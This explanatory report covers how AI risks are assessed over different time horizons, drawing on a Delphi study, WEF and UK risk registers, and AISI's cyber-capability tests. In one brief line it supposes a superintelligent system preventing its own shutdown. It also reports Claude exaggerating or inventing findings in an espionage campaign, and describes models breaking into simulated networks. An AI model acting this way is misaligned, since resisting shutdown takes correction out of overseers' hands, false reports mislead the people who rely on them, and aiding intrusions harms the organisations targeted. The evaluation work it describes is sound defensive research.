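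The best answer to the sceptics is that people may not be able to use the checkpoints. Swoboda and colleagues agree that people will face important choices before anyone builds a superintelligent system, but note that they can use those choices only if they recognise a dangerous system and cooperate to stop it. Models have shown abilities their developers did not predict, and no leading laboratory joined the pause requested in the 2023 open letter. Waiting for a checkpoint therefore makes sense only if people have already begun to decide what to test for, what result should stop a project and who has the authority to stop it.

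Swoboda and colleagues have a weaker case for dismissing the later checkpoints. They argue that a superintelligent system could obtain resources, hack into weapons facilities and prevent its own shutdown. But this follows almost automatically from the definition of superintelligence, which includes superhuman planning and persuasion, and it does not show that anyone will build such a system.

Sætra and Danaher write that an assessor has to avoid both failing to perceive real existential risks and conjuring up imaginary ones. In risk management, a company may acknowledge a danger and still decide to tolerate it for now, and a sceptic could coherently take the same position on existential risks. That position would not satisfy critics who regard the choice of which risks to discuss as political. Sætra and Danaher recognise that someone who believes talk of extinction serves the interests of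 AI companies is unlikely to work with those companies on a risk matrix.

### Different methods and different dates

Catastrophic risks can need different methods without belonging to a later period, though people often infer the later period from the difference in methods. In the invented example, an assessor has to estimate Danger A by counting and Danger B by judgement, but B is as likely this year as in any other. A one-year assessment that leaves B out will therefore understate the expected deaths by half.

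The method needed to assess a harm can vary independently of when the harm occurs. Chin cites a classification of harms that lists reversibility, recurrence and timeframe separately. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, but no incident record includes the worst attack they might carry out on a power grid, so assessing this present danger requires judgement. AI's effect on employment may take decades to unfold, but much of the evidence will be ordinary data on jobs and wages.

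The confusion leads to errors in both directions. Richards and colleagues infer that a risk is distant because it is hard to estimate, but a danger can be both hard to estimate and close at hand. Someone who has shown that a catastrophe could happen soon may make the opposite mistake, expect incident records to reveal it, and relax after a few quiet years. Danger B has a 99.9% chance of producing a quiet decade.

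A single danger may need two methods of assessment and two time horizons. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, manipulation and insecurity begin long before the collapse in 2040, and investigators can count many of the early cases as they occur. Estimating the probability of the collapse requires judgement about how those harms would interact.

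## Choosing one assessment horizon or several

An assessor has to choose how many years the risk estimates will cover. Some surveys use one period for every risk, while other surveys and some governments use several periods or separate documents. AI companies often set no period and instead wait for a model to reach a stated capability. The choice matters most when the annual probability of a catastrophe is rising, because adding one year can then change which risk ranks higher.

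### How a horizon can reverse a ranking

The chance that an event happens at least once within T years is

P(T) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_T)

Here p₁ is the probability that the event happens in the first year, p₂ is the probability that it happens in the second year if it has not happened yet, and so on. Each bracket is the chance of getting through one year without the event. If the annual probability changes from year to year, the assessor needs a separate estimate for each year.

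Suppose harm A is steady fraud that costs $10 billion a year, and event B is a single catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. B's probability is 0.01% in the first year and doubles each year. Its expected loss over a period is its cumulative probability multiplied by $10 trillion.

| Years covered | A's total loss | B's expected loss if its probability doubles yearly | B's expected loss if its probability quadruples yearly |
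|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 2 | $20 billion | $3 billion | $5 billion |
| 3 | $30 billion | $7 billion | $21 billion |
| 4 | $40 billion | $15 billion | $85 billion |
| 5 | $50 billion | $31 billion | $339 billion |
| 6 | $60 billion | $63 billion | $1,328 billion |

If the probability doubles, an assessor with a five-year horizon ranks A first, while one with a six-year horizon ranks B first. If it quadruples, B takes the lead in year four, and the five-year assessor ranks it far above A. In both cases A ranks first at three years and B at six, but the ranking at five years depends on a growth rate that nobody knows well.

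The five-year total also doesn't show changes within the period. A ranks first over the five years, but with yearly doubling, B's expected loss in the fifth year is about $16 billion, against $10 billion for A. Publishing a probability for each year would reveal this and let readers apply whatever horizon they need.

The year in which B takes the lead also depends on the other assumptions. With annual doubling, B takes the lead in year two if the starting probability is 0.1%, and in year ten if it is 0.001%. The doubling must also end eventually, since a probability that started at 0.01% would pass 100% in year fifteen. If better defences hold the annual probability steady after year five, B does not take the lead until year nine. If they hold it steady after year four, B never takes the lead, because its expected loss stays at $8 billion a year. The growth rate cannot be inferred from measurements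 of AI capability alone, since a model that completes tasks twice as long does not make a catastrophe twice as likely.

### One horizon for 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, applied a single five-year horizon to 24 risks, from discrimination and scams to AI that pursues its own goals. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's answers and reasons. The researchers recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025. The specialists rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

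Each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, which allowed somebody to judge that a risk would probably do moderate damage but might do far worse. The levels covered ten areas of harm, including privacy, civil rights and democratic norms. Two of the areas have numerical limits that are easy to compare:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
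| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The researchers kept the second description short to avoid tying the experts to a particular policy, and accepted that experts may have imagined different measures.

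Under business as usual, the average expert estimate gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power. All 24 stayed at 5% or more. The five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual were these:

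| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Under 10% |

A shared horizon lets assessors compare false information, which people already encounter every day, with capabilities that could help somebody build a weapon. The two score almost the same on average severity, but dangerous capabilities score far higher on the chance of catastrophe. An assessor using separate horizons for present harms and catastrophes could not have seen either result.

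The researchers warn against combining their percentages as if the risks were independent, because they did not ask for a joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. An AI-designed bioweapon, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Treating 18 risks as independent, each with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, would give an 85% chance of at least one.

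The research team's summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, adds that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the paper cautions that its figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies" and calls 10% a reference level with no objective standing.

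### What counts as a catastrophe in the Delphi study

The top level's two thresholds, a million deaths or $100 billion, imply a value of $100,000 per death. The US Department of Transportation has valued preventing one death at more than $10 million in recent years. At that value, a million deaths would be equivalent to more than $10 trillion, which is more than 100 times the financial threshold. Two experts could therefore both give a risk a 15% chance of catastrophe while one was thinking of a mass-casualty attack and the other of a very expensive year of cybercrime. The researchers acknowledge that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify.

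Ordinary harms can also reach $100 billion if they continue for long enough. After pilot testing, the researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some listed risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. One participant wrote that it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year even with practical measures. Over five years that comes to $100 billion, so an expert who added up the annual losses could have classed biased hiring and lending as a catastrophe even though no single disaster had occurred.

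The horizon thus affects the label as well as the probability. Harm A in the worked example costs $50 billion over five years, which falls in a gap between the severe level, which ends at $10 billion, and the catastrophic level. Over ten years, at the same rate, it costs $100 billion and becomes catastrophic. An assessor could avoid this by reporting deaths and money separately and stating whether a loss has to come from one event.

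The researchers chose five years because they thought, reasonably, that three years might tie the experts too closely to current capabilities, while ten or fifteen would add a lot of uncertainty without clearly making the results more useful. But a five-year total does not show whether the danger is rising. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities could mean about 4.7% every year, or about 0.75% in the first year, doubling annually to 12% in the fifth. Over ten years, the constant rate gives a total of 38%. Continued doubling would make a catastrophe almost certain by year eight, which is a good reason not to extrapolate that pattern. With yearly figures, a government would know whether it needed protection immediately or had a few years to build it.

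The choice of participants may have raised the estimates. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do, and each participant rated only their own specialist fields. The study also cites evidence that subject experts often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled generalist forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for a catastrophe that kills around 800 million people. That threshold is so much higher than the study's that both sets of estimates could be right.

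### One list at two and ten years

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* assesses a single list of risks over different periods. More than 1,300 people from business, universities, governments and civil society judged 33 global risks, including inflation, war and pollution. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came 30th over the next two years and fifth over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk. A minister who read only one of these rankings could reasonably leave AI off the agenda or put it near the top, depending on which one they read.

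Part of the gap comes from how the list divides the subject. Misinformation ranked second over two years and cyber insecurity sixth, and AI contributes to both. The World Economic Forum suggests that AI ranked only 30th because respondents see its dangers as fairly distant, or count them under more current risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. The ranking is a judgement about timing if respondents think the dangers are distant, but if they count them elsewhere, it mostly reflects how the Forum named its categories, and near-term harm from AI is larger than the ranking implies.

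The Forum also published a ranking for 2026 alone, in which AI came eighth. Its question differed from the one behind the two- and ten-year rankings, so AI's changing position across the three doesn't show that people expect the danger to fall after 2026 and then rise again. For 2026, respondents picked the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis, and 4% picked AI. For the other two rankings, they scored the severity of every risk from 1 to 7, and the Forum averaged the scores. A small group with strong fears can lift a risk into the top ten when each person has one vote, but it has much less effect on an average. None of the rankings gives a probability, so nobody can use them to calculate an expected loss.

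The choice of respondents also matters. In a separate survey from 2025, more than 11,000 people in 116 economies chose the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. AI ranked first in Germany and second in Ghana, so a two-year horizon does not by itself make AI rank low.

### Britain's acute and chronic risks

The British government assesses acute and chronic risks in separate documents. Its National Risk Register covers acute risks, which the Cabinet Office defines as discrete events that require an emergency response. Chronic risks are long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, communities, the national way of life or security. In August 2023, the government left chronic risks out of the register, including climate change, antimicrobial resistance and AI, as Owen reported in *Climate change dropped from government risk register* (2023). It wanted to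 make the register more usable for emergency planners and to assess chronic risks through a separate process. That process produced the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis*, which covers 26 medium- to long-term risks.

The distinction between acute and chronic risks is about how quickly a harm unfolds, not how soon it begins. Loss of control over AI might take hours and still be twenty years away, while AI's slow effect on employment may already have begun. In 2023 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, criticised the register for leaving AI out of its acute risks, pointing out that AI could make accidents, cyberattacks and false information worse. The register had acknowledged that AI risks were both chronic and acute.

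Officials have since covered AI in several places. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in February 2026, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the science department kept a separate AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios.

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, added seven risks, including interference in elections and other democratic processes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the new scenarios also cover cyberattacks on water systems, digital infrastructure and the police, and that some could in theory cause mass casualties. Defence Online (2026) linked the update to AI, which is making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common. Some of AI's dangers are therefore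 now on the list of acute risks, though they are not labelled as AI risks.

By October the government was also preparing for sudden failures of AI itself, which would be acute events however the registers label AI. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on how to respond to serious incidents involving autonomous AI agents, which could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments normally plan for. The government is also considering whether a cybersecurity bill should protect essential services against loss of control.

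Separate documents suit readers with different jobs. A local emergency planner needs to know which hospitals would lose power in an attack, and gains little from a chapter on skills shortages. The register itself has used two horizons, judging the likelihood of attacks over two years and of accidents and natural hazards over five. The drawback of separate documents is that readers cannot compare the two lists. A risk that appears only in the chronic analysis is not ranked against the acute risks, so a minister with one budget for both gets no help in dividing it. By contrast, the World Economic Forum's survey ranks the same risk at both two and ten years, so readers can see its position change.

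### Capability thresholds

AI companies have mostly avoided fixed time horizons for their most serious risks. Instead, they describe a dangerous capability, test new models for it and commit to stronger safeguards once a model has it. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. Once a model reaches that level, whether next month or in ten years, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it.

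This means the company doesn't have to argue about dates. In the worked example, it would not need to know whether B's probability doubles or quadruples, because a test result would trigger the protection. But a test gives little warning, and some defences take years to build. The result may also be unclear. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but it applied stricter security because it could no longer rule this out. Companies can also rewrite their own rules, and *Time* reported in 2026 that Anthropic had dropped the main pledge of its safety policy.

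Capability thresholds don't help much in comparing catastrophes with present harms. AI can already discriminate against job applicants and help with fraud, so a list of thresholds for future capabilities leaves these harms out. An assessor who relied on the list would know when to be more careful about weapons but not whether weapons deserved more attention than fraud.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) adds dates to this approach. Companies can sign the code voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to developers of the most advanced models, who commit to defining risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. They also commit to estimating when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution,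 and they have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

Such an arrival date can supply part of the cumulative-probability formula. Suppose a developer thinks the next tier is equally likely to arrive at the start of year three or year five. Suppose also that a catastrophe is impossible before then and has a 1% chance of happening each year afterwards. Early arrival leaves three dangerous years within a five-year horizon, and late arrival leaves one. The average probability of catastrophe is about 2% over five years and 6.8% over ten. Assessors with different horizons can therefore use the same set of dates, if somebody also estimates the danger after arrival.

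### Whether catastrophic risks crowd out present harms

Many critics of a shared assessment worry mainly that once extinction is on the list, people will stop caring about discrimination and fraud. Swoboda and colleagues break this worry down into causal steps. Talk of extinction would first have to lead to something else, such as more hype and investment in AI or more prominence for technology executives, which would then have to draw effort away from present harms. They doubt several of these steps. For example, the success of ChatGPT may explain the surges in both investment and worry about extinction. But they accept that executives who resist regulation and propose to regulate themselves could well distract from current harms.

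The best experimental evidence on public opinion comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines about existential risks, each with a short introduction. Another group read about immediate risks, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

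Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines in points on each scale. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
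| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take existential risks more seriously, and in February they also raised concern about immediate ones. Only the fall of 0.42 points in May fits the idea of distraction. It narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051), and the larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. Participants in June also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones in every group. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair reading of the mixed results and more cautious than their paper's title.

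The experiments tested a mild version of the worry. Participants saw five headlines once, whereas the public has read such stories for years. More importantly, someone can rate both kinds of harm highly, but a regulator with twenty inspectors cannot send all twenty to both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, notes that the results do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

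Making people choose between risks would be a closer test of the real problem, and one question in the Delphi study did this by asking all the experts to name up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, but disinformation was close behind with 22.1%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked 20th by severity. These experts had thought about catastrophic risks at length and still gave some of their few votes to harms already under way. However, the researchers did not vary what the experts read beforehand, so we cannot tell how they would have voted if they had not been considering catastrophe.

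Institutions do sometimes give up one subject for another. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. This displacement only partly fits the critics' account, because the government justified it by national security rather than the risk of extinction, and the institute's new work on crime included fraud, a present harm. The decision also does not show whether Britain as a whole now does less about biased software, since other public bodies enforce the law on discrimination.

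A shared assessment also does not require a shared budget. The Delphi researchers did not ask what any measure would cost or how well it would work, so a government cannot use their ranking alone to decide where to spend money. A cheap audit that removes bias from a widely used hiring tool may deserve funding before an expensive project that barely reduces a much larger risk.

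## Dating cyber-attack capabilities

Of the catastrophic AI risks that assessors track, cyberattack is the one where AI's capabilities are best measured. A tester can build a network, tell a model to break in and see whether it succeeds, whereas nobody can safely run the equivalent test with a pathogen. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests the most advanced models, has used such results to estimate how fast the capability is growing. It sharply raised its estimate in February 2026, and within a few months two new models had exceeded the revised estimate too.

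### How AISI measures a cyber time horizon

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies the task time horizon to hacking. In each self-contained task, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system, using skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without seeing its source code). A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

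The model can use up to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes, on each task. AISI uses the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths to estimate the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, that length was 16 minutes. The figure applies only to tasks like those in the test, with the same token limit.

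METR usually uses a 50% success threshold, which gives a longer time horizon for the same model than an 80% threshold does. The stricter threshold suits hacking because an attack often needs many steps to work. If ten steps each had an 80% chance of success and the attacker could not retry any of them, the whole attack would succeed about 11% of the time. At 50% per step, it would succeed about 0.1% of the time.

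To find the rate of growth, AISI takes the most capable models at each date and fits an exponential curve to their horizons:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

Here H₀ is the starting horizon, t is the number of months since then, and D is the doubling time. Reaching a longer horizon H therefore takes t = D × log₂(H/H₀) months. AISI describes the curve as an imperfect model and warns against reading it as a prediction or a fixed law.

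### Revisions to the doubling time

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers introduced "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. The first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in a year and the second by 5.9. Leaving out each model in turn gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the February estimate did not depend on any one model.

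Two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, then did much better than either trend. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in early April 2026 and at first restricted it to about 50 companies, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

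Extrapolating from the release of Sonnet 4.5 shows how far off the earlier rates were. For the horizon to grow from 16 minutes to 8 hours, it would have to increase by a factor of 30, or about 4.9 doublings. At 8 months per doubling, that would take 39 months, until January 2029. At 4.7 months per doubling, it would take only 23 months, until about September 2027.

AISI's test has six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview a little over six months after Sonnet 4.5. AISI's results include a slightly later version of the model, which could add some weeks to that gap, but even the faster trend was wrong by more than a year. An assessor using the November rate and a three-year horizon would have left out the capability, although it arrived within the first year.

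Part of the error could come from the starting point, because a single model may lie below the curve. But if the best models of September 2025 had a horizon of 64 minutes, four times that of Sonnet 4.5, the two rates would still have predicted 23 and 14 months. The surprise does not justify a new rate. Taken literally, 4.9 doublings in six months would mean one every 1.3 months and growth of several hundredfold a year, but two models are too few to support that extrapolation.

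For comparison, METR originally estimated a doubling time of about seven months for software work. AISI used METR's later data to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for the period since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put it at about 3.6 months on tasks that are largely software. The table applies each rate to the same 4.9 doublings.

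| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time from 16 minutes to 8 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 2.8 times | 39 months | January 2029 |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 5.9 times | 23 months | September 2027 |
| 4.2 months (AISI, from METR's data) | 7.2 times | 21 months | June 2027 |
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 10 times | 18 months | March 2027 |
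| Observed | – | About 6 months | April 2026 |

Even METR's latest rate gives a date almost a year too late. The two organisations' similar figures are some evidence that the growth is real and not a quirk of one set of tasks. This evidence is weaker than two fully independent results would be, because both organisations test many of the same models and programming is a large part of hacking.

### Why the test could not give an upper limit

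A tester can find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80% only if the model fails some of the tasks. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on tasks near that length. A model that starts to fail at 15 hours would get the same results as one that starts to fail at 100 hours, so AISI gives both models very wide upper error bars.

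The lower limit is also less firm than the perfect score suggests. Six tasks are a small sample of the eight-hour hacking tasks that AISI could have chosen. A model that can solve only 61% of such tasks would have about a 5% chance of solving all six in a random sample. Repeated attempts show how reliably a model solves those six tasks, but not how it would do on others. AISI also has few timings of human experts for the six longest tasks.

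The token limit lowers the results. GPT-5.5 always completed five of the six long tasks within 2.5 million tokens, and it completed the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. AISI keeps the limit to compare old and new models, and because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. It also uses a simple scaffold (the software that lets a model run commands and use tools), which probably lowers the results further. A determined attacker could use more tokens and a better scaffold.

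Errors in the human times also distort the horizon. Failures on long tasks mislabelled as short lower a strong model's 80% horizon, while successes on short tasks mislabelled as long raise the best models' 50% horizons. METR (2026) found by one method that correcting for these errors could cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from no cut to 60%. A 30% cut is about half a doubling, or less than two months at METR's current doubling rate. An error of that size matters for a horizon quoted in hours but hardly changes an arrival date.

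### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI also tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks where an attack requires many connected steps. In spring 2026 it had two, both small and undefended, and the model began with some access. The first, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours. The second, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system.

The April version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed Cooling Tower. AISI cautioned that the Cooling Tower result did not show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching that equipment. A newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain the difference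 between three successes and six. The first success on Cooling Tower is more informative. It came from a revision of an existing model, so an assessor who watches only for new product names can miss a change in capability.

These runs used up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the budget in the time-horizon test, and AISI expected that a larger budget would have produced better results. A model's capability therefore depends partly on how much an attacker spends running it.

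AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company network with stronger security controls. It published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no way in that AISI deliberately left open. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI worked on the network for five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

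| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median running time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. That duration is the model's running time, not a task time horizon. AISI spent five months building the range, but this does not show how long human experts would need to break in. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

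OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. AISI considered that its results supported the rating, particularly on the second criterion. The framework exists to prevent "severe harm", which its April 2025 version defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The rating therefore connects the test to catastrophic risk, but it describes the model's capabilities without estimating how likely anyone is to use them.

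### From a test result to damage

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several ways Zero Energy differs from a real company. The network had automatic security controls but no security staff to watch for intruders or respond to them. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. AISI also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. The test is good evidence that the models can move through a hardened network, but much weaker evidence that they can get into one from outside.

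AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. OpenAI told the *Guardian* that it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for risky requests and extra checks on customers who wanted fuller access. These measures help only while capable models stay under their developers' control. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

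Some of the omissions make the results understate what the models can do. The models had no internet access, and a smaller network gives an attacker fewer ways in. AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", which is reasonable as a description of the models' abilities. But the results don't establish a minimum success rate for attacks on real companies, because AISI did not test the models against human defenders.

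Tests on real software give a more mixed picture of the same generation of models. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in actual products. The success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are not an exact measure of difficulty. But a model that solved Zero Energy in every completed run still failed most of Irregular's hard challenges, so success on one range does not show that it can break into every network.

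Another objection is that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's horizons with data OpenAI and Google had published on their internal AI use. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would only delay an arrival date by about 18 months at METR's latest doubling rate. But Naam also found that the gap was widening, which would mean that horizons in real work double more slowly than METR's.

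Naam's data cover research in AI companies, where goals are often vague and good results are hard to recognise. Hacking is more like a benchmark task because a break-in either works or fails, so the gap may be smaller for hacking. Nobody has published comparable figures for real attackers.

The tests also measure only attack, not defence. Within a few weeks, companies that used Mythos Preview for defence found "many thousands" of flaws that they estimated to be of high or critical severity, according to Logan Graham of Anthropic, quoted in The Decoder. Some found twice as many as they would normally find in a year. Those discoveries reduce risk only after someone fixes the flaws and customers install the fixes. Meanwhile, an attacker with a similar model may find the same flaws and needs only one of them to work.

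The security firm XBOW, which tested the model separately, found it excellent at detecting flaws but weaker at some tasks that require judgement. XBOW also found that access to a running system often matters more than access to source code, since many weaknesses come from how a company has set up and connected its software. That may help defenders, who can examine their own systems freely. It also means a software company cannot find every weakness in advance by checking its code.

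AISI accepts that its trend cannot predict when AI will reach any particular threshold or how well models would do against defended systems. The arrival date in the worked example therefore refers to a test score, not to any damage.

### Attacks on record

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped a spying campaign in which hackers used its programming tool, Claude Code. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the tool carried out 80–90% of the operation, from initial research on the targets to preparing the stolen data. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government bodies. Anthropic attributed it with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) adds that the hackers succeeded in breaking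 in in only a small number of cases, and that Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented its findings.

A model can be useful to a spy before it can complete a whole attack alone, so it is risky to wait for a long task time horizon. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, about two weeks before it released Sonnet 4.5. The models available to the hackers probably had 80% time horizons of about 15 minutes on AISI's tasks. That was enough because people chose the targets and approved the important steps, while the AI did many shorter pieces of work.

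The 80–90% figure describes how the hackers divided the work between themselves and AI. It does not measure uplift, which is how much AI improved their results. Without AI, a state-sponsored group with skilled staff might have broken into the same organisations more slowly or attempted fewer of them. Anthropic could see what its own tool did but had no similar campaign without AI to compare it with.

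The largest recent theft is even harder to attribute to AI. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in digital currency from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Condon (2026) reports in *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* that the theft took only minutes and that the FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. Binance promised to reimburse its customers in full and said it had set aside enough to cover 90% of the missing assets.

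Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that Binance's early inquiries focused on an engineer's compromised laptop. Neither the compromise nor the speed of the theft shows that AI made a difference.

TraderTraitor had already stolen $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025, so it could carry out enormous thefts before the newest models existed. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, describes thousands of "seemingly automated" transactions used to hide the money's origin, but ordinary software can automate transactions too. Before labelling the whole $6.3 billion "AI-assisted", the keeper of an incident database would need evidence that the thieves would have failed, or taken less, without AI.

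### A range from theft to catastrophe

Cyber-attacks cause near-term harm and also pose a catastrophic risk. Spies and thieves already do damage, some of it with AI, and an attack that cuts off power or water to millions of people for weeks could kill on a large scale. The $6.3 billion Binance theft falls between everyday fraud and that kind of disaster. It counts as "severe" on the financial scale of the Delphi study of 24 risks, where the catastrophic level is $100 billion, about 16 times as much.

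Separate capability dates would not neatly divide this range of harms. A model that can move through a company's network might help someone steal designs, extort money or reach the controls of a power station. The outcome depends heavily on the attacker's aim, the target and the quality of its defences. The worst attacks may require further abilities, such as causing lasting physical damage, but completing the Cooling Tower simulation does not show whether a model has them.

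An assessor can estimate the chance that losses will exceed each of several levels instead of choosing one label. The annual figures below are invented, and the five-year figures assume that the annual ones stay constant.

| Loss from a single AI-assisted attack | Annual probability | Probability over five years |
|---|---|---|
| More than $1 billion | 50% | 97% |
| More than $10 billion | 10% | 41% |
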